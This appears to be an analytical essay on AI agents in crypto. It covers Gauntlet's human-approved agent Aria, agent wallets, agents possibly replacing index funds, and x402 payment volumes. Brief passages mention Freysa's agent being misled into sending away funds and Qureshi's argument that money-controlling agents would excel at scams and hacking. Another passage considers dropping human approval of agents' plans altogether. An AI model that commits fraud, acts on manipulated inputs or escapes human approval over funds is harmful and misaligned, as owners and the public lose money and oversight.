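The best evidence of Chitra's views on unsupervised agents is how his company, Gauntlet, uses its own agent, Aria. Aria has no signing keys and needs human approval to change live systems. This setup allows for the model sometimes being wrong or misled, and it prevents Aria from signing away funds as Freysa's agent did. So Chitra is willing to give agents serious work, and his caution is mostly about what they can do without permission.

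Human approval has limits too. The one-word change that ruined ColdCard went unnoticed for five years, and a tired reviewer could miss something similar in an agent's hundredth code change of the week. Approval is also slow, which matters if an agent needs to react to a falling market within seconds. Gauntlet's proposal to give agents narrow permissions through Aera would address the delay, but it would bring back the problems of writing good rules.

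In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025), Bill Marino and Ari Juels take a broader view of the danger. They argue that particular properties of cryptocurrency and smart contracts open new ways for AI to do harm, and they call for technical research to make such access safer. Chitra agrees that an agent becomes more dangerous once it can move funds by itself. But Gauntlet's precautions, which protect owners from their own agents, don't protect the public from an agent that has no owner or whose owner wants it to steal.

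Haseeb Qureshi, Chitra's co-host, addressed that second danger in Bankless' *Crypto's Not Made for Humans, It's for AI*. He asked what an agent controlling its own money could do better than a person, and answered, "crime", giving scams and hacking as examples. He reasoned that the threat of punishment doesn't restrain an AI agent because nobody can put it in jail. Chitra's remarks about ColdCard and the precautions around Aria don't show whether he agrees with Qureshi.

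Qureshi nevertheless thinks crypto suits AI better than people. He pointed out that signing a large transaction still frightens him after ten years of using crypto. People are bad at protecting their own money, and a program can check every character of an address every time. But checking the address doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong recipient, as Freysa's agent did.

Defenders of agents can also point to thefts that didn't involve them. In 2026 North Korean hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in 20 minutes, using a developer's compromised laptop and 50 transactions that had been signed in advance. That is about 35,000 times the upper estimate for the Grok-linked wallet. The comparison makes agents look safer than they may be, because they still control far less money than exchanges do, and total losses are a poor measure of safety per dollar. But the theft does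 show that human control doesn't guarantee security, especially when people sign transactions before checking them.

The stronger case for agent wallets is that an owner can decide in advance how much to risk. Someone who gives an agent $200 in a separate wallet, and keeps the key to their savings on another device, can lose at most $200. Zealynx cites one company, Walbi, whose trading agents made about 187,000 trades in a single public test, so people are willing to try them. But a $200 agent is of limited use to a serious investor, and raising the limit to make it more useful also raises the amount an attacker can take.

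## Agents as investors and customers

A $200 agent can run errands and make small bets, but it can't do much for a person's savings. On 11 August 2026, Chitra discussed a larger role for agents on *Frictionless with Logan Jastremski*, whose host runs the investment firm Frictionless Capital. In his notes for the interview, Jastremski lists "Agents as the next interface layer and the potential unbundling of ETFs". An ETF, or exchange-traded fund, is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Many ETFs are passive, meaning they copy an index such as the S&P 500 instead of paying a manager to pick stocks.

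A machine-generated summary of the interview attributes a bolder forecast to Chitra, that personal AI agents will replace passive index funds and that trading will spread out over time instead of concentrating at particular moments. Jastremski's notes loosely support the first part, though they use the word "potential", and don't mention the second. The forecast is therefore a second-hand account of Chitra's view, and the notes give no reasons for it. Possible reasons come from the rest of the interview's outline and from other people who make a similar case.

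### AI as a stack of separate businesses

The interview was mainly about open-source AI splitting into separate layers, which the notes match with parts of DeFi:

- A harness, the software that lets a model use tools, corresponds to a wallet. Each is the part the user deals with.
- A router, which picks a model or supplier for each request, corresponds to a service that compares prices across crypto exchanges before placing a trade.
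- Models correspond to DeFi protocols.
- Inference providers, whose computers run the models, correspond to the people who deposit the funds that a DeFi exchange trades with.

When different companies supply these layers, the one that controls the harness has a lot of influence over which of the others get business. Chitra has a stake in this because his firm backed Nous, which makes the Hermes harness.

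The same reasoning applies to funds. An ETF provider chooses an index, buys and holds the shares, and adjusts the holdings when the index changes. An agent could do the choosing and adjusting while a broker or a blockchain holds the assets. The outline pairs this idea with "preference expression", which presumably means people would tell an agent what they want to own instead of picking the closest available fund.

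Chitra may be more interested in the trading of computing power on a blockchain than in agents that invest. That trading is described in Jastremski's notes as "the real crypto × AI opportunity."

### Who would give up an index fund?

Portage's *Are Thematic Equity Products on the Cusp of Tech Disruption* (2026) makes a similar argument about thematic ETFs, which hold companies from one industry or trend. Investors used to need a committee they trusted to define the theme, but now they can describe it themselves and have software assemble the portfolio. They could ask, for example, for US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and more than 20% of sales from AI infrastructure. Portage adds that small thematic funds were never especially easy to trade, since a fund with $200 million in assets has a wider gap between its buying and selling prices than SPY, a very large S&P 500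 fund.

The argument is much weaker for broad index funds, which Chitra reportedly expects agents to replace. These funds became popular because academics told people to stop paying for stock-picking and buy every stock in proportion to its market value, as Levine recounts in *AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund* (2026). Someone who follows that advice has no preferences for an agent to express. They also pay very little, since some S&P 500 funds charge 0.03% a year, or $3 on a $10,000 investment. An agent that reads company reports and adjusts a portfolio all year would have to cost almost nothing to run, or do noticeably better than the index.

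Taxes are another obstacle in the United States. harryzorus (2026), in *The Prompt Portfolio Paradox*, explains that an ETF can hand shares that have risen in value to a large trading firm without recognising a taxable gain. A person who owns the shares directly can't do this. If their agent buys stock for $1,000 and sells it for $1,500, they owe $75 at a 15% tax rate on gains. They owe tax again each time the agent sells at a gain to adjust the portfolio.

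Direct owners do have one tax advantage. They can sell stocks that have fallen and use the losses to offset other gains, whereas a fund can't pass its losses on to its investors. This helps less over time, as most of the holdings come to be worth more than their owner paid for them.

So agents look more likely to take business from niche funds than from the big, cheap ones. An investor who wants to own the whole market except for three companies might also prefer an agent, but most index fund investors want to avoid making decisions.

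### Trading spread over the day

The idea that agents would spread out trading makes more sense. Index funds do much of their trading at the end of the day because providers calculate an index's daily value from closing prices. A fund that buys at noon may pay more than the closing price and fall behind the index. When an index adds a company, many funds want the same shares at the same moment, and other traders know this in advance. A personal agent doesn't have to match an index, so it can wait to trade.

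Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Chitra's, that one fund trades $100 million of shares at the close. If 100,000 agents each traded $1,000 instead, the total would be the same, but spread evenly over 24 hours it would come to about $69,000 a minute.

This assumes a market that never closes. If trading were limited to the regular US stock session of six and a half hours, the figure would rise to about $256,000 a minute. Crypto exchanges already run around the clock, so the idea fits better if more conventional assets move onto blockchains, another topic of the interview.

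The calculation also assumes that the agents act independently. Suppose that 60,000 of them run on the same model, and a bad inflation report leads them all to sell within a minute. They would trade $60 million, more than 860 times the even rate. This could be worse than the fund's single large trade. Many buyers and sellers gather at the close, expecting heavy trading, but there may be few buyers for a sudden sale at three in the morning.

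Chitra's co-host Haseeb Qureshi told Bankless in March 2026 about a similar problem with Conway agents, which try to earn enough to pay for their own computing. If the owner's only instruction is to make money, he said, an agent will try what "all the 5,000 other Conways before it have tried", because it stays close to the centre of its training data. He was talking about business ideas and gave no measurements, but the argument applies just as well to trading.

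Developers could reduce the bunching by having each agent wait a random time before it trades. This should work for routine adjustments, where a few hours rarely matter. It's less likely to work in a panic, because owners would want their own agents to sell first and would switch the delay off. Differences between users' goals would help more, but people who buy index funds mostly share one goal, so giving each of them an agent wouldn't necessarily produce much variety.

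### Bots as customers and founders

Chitra, Qureshi and Tom Schmidt hosted an episode of *The Chopping Block* with Erik Voorhees in which the panel debated whether a company's first paying customer might soon be a bot, and whether crypto's best use might be "building tools for robots instead of humans". Unchained doesn't attribute either idea to a particular speaker, so Chitra's contribution to the discussion is unclear.

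An AI agent could be a good customer for some businesses. A company that sells market data usually asks buyers to open an account and choose a monthly plan. An agent with a wallet could instead make a one-time purchase of a single page of data for a cent. In most cases a person still supplies the money, but the agent picks the seller.

The panel also discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It launched on 28 January 2026 and grew to more than 1.5 million agents, according to IBM. One owner can run many agents, so that figure isn't a count of people. The lawyers who host Paul, Weiss' *Claws and Effect* asked how much of the activity was autonomous and how much was directed by people. The same question had come up about Truth Terminal in 2024. Crypto promoters soon arrived, and Unchained's notes refer to the "memecoin carpet-bombing of Moltbook".

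Chitra, Qureshi and Robert Leshner hosted a later episode with threadguy. According to its notes, "the group" went further and imagined agents launching protocols, raising capital and transacting without any interface for people. In practice, an agent would write a smart contract, put it on a blockchain and invite other agents to deposit money. Those agents would read the code and call its functions directly, so nobody would need to build a website.

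Unchained names Chitra individually only on another subject, saying that he and Leshner "revisit the hidden counterparty risks of early crypto". Counterparty risk is the danger that whoever holds or owes you money fails to return it. An agent that raises capital would create the same risk, and it would be harder to deal with. If the money disappeared, depositors would have to find out who set the agent up, which the blockchain may not show.

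Chitra is not known to have discussed AI agents in a Bankless interview. The topics listed for Bankless' *Tarun Chitra on whether Code is Law* are mostly governance, regulation and his outlook on life.

### Qureshi's case for machines

Qureshi's own views are much better documented. He set them out in a February 2026 essay, *Crypto was not made for humans*, which starts with an admission about his firm, Dragonfly. When Dragonfly invests in a start-up, both sides sign a legal contract, often even when a smart contract already handles the tokens. Both have engineers who can check code, but they trust a judge to do something reasonable if the deal goes wrong.

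Chitra thinks an agent would have the opposite preference and choose a smart contract over a legal one. A legal dispute can take years and its outcome depends on the court, judge and jury, whereas a smart contract runs as written. Two agents could negotiate its terms, check the code for unexpected behaviour and sign, all within minutes. He adds that software can hold a blockchain wallet but not a bank account.

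Qureshi therefore predicts a "self-driving wallet". The user states a goal, such as taking less risk, and the agent finds suitable DeFi services and moves the funds. He told Bankless that an agent might compare 14 protocols, while a person would look at three or five, or only at the biggest. Protocols that rely on a familiar name would then have to compete on terms, and users would keep more of the benefit. The wallet is close to the "next interface layer" in Jastremski's notes, and it would threaten popular DeFi apps just as personal portfolios would threaten thematic ETFs.

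The weak point in Qureshi's argument is that it relies on the agent's preference. The agent's owner bears the loss when a contract has a bug, so the owner has the same reasons as Dragonfly to want a judge. Ryan Sean Adams, one of Bankless's hosts, raised a similar objection, saying that agents working for people would still receive a credit card and produce legal documents because their employers like that. Qureshi's argument is stronger for very small or very fast deals, where nobody would go to court anyway.

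Smart contracts are also less predictable than he suggests. The same code with the same inputs always gives the same result, but the inputs include market prices and other people's transactions, which can change after an agent checks a deal but before the network carries it out.

As evidence that agents already work together, the essay cites a Moltbook post titled "Web3 agents: Why can't we find each other?", in which an agent looks for partners to audit DeFi code. The post doesn't show agents completing a job together.

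Qureshi expects people to approve an agent's plans for now, but eventually to stop because "you're not adding anything to the equation". Chitra's company, Gauntlet, still requires human approval for Aria's changes to live systems. That may only reflect the larger sums Gauntlet manages, or the state of the models in 2026, so it doesn't prove that Chitra disagrees with Qureshi about the long run.

### What agents were paying for in 2026

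x402, a payment standard launched in May 2025, is the best test so far of whether agents are becoming customers. A program requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in stablecoins (tokens designed to track the value of a currency, usually the dollar), and the server checks the payment and sends the data. According to Bitquery, which analyses blockchain records, the exchange takes about a second.

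There are many x402 payments, but they add up to little money. In September 2026, Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains, worth about $52.7 million, or an average of 26 cents each (*Who's Actually Paying?*, 2026). By comparison, Virtuals alone collected more than $35 million in fees during two months of the agent-token boom. Hodge also concluded that most of the x402 volume didn't come from agents and that much of it wasn't commerce. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15 million across 109.6 million transactions.

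Visa also says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, although its own totals give a mean of about 14 cents. Visa probably means the typical payment, since a few larger transfers can raise the mean. Chainalysis data in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* show that payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value by early 2026. The same article reports that the launch of a token called PING caused an early surge in transactions, so part of the apparent demand came from speculation.

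Spending hasn't grown steadily either. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that it fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Cryptopolitan (2026) counted 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, the most of any week that year, but they were worth just $367,950. At that rate, a year of payments would total about $19 million. Even these figures may overstate what AI agents buy because, as Bitquery points out, a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI controls a wallet.

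Shopping through a mainstream assistant works differently. Hodge describes a standard from OpenAI and Stripe that lets users complete a purchase within a conversation. Qureshi told Bankless in March 2026 that OpenAI's assistant might show someone a rug from a Shopify store, but the person has to press a button to approve the purchase, which is charged to their credit card. He expected OpenAI to keep that step for at least five years because the liability was too great. Card companies also have a reason to want it, because they have no settled way to decide whether an owner can get the money back if an agent buys the wrong rug while the owner sleeps.

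Qureshi expected cautious people to stay with cards and adventurous ones to give their agents stablecoins. The size of the purchase may matter more than the buyer's temperament. Someone buying a $300 rug wants to be able to dispute the charge, and the card fee is small relative to the price. On a one-cent request for data, a fixed card fee of 30 cents would be 30 times the price, and nobody will dispute a cent. But an owner won't approve thousands of one-cent payments by hand, and CryptoSlate identifies wallets' approval steps as the main remaining obstacle to such payments.
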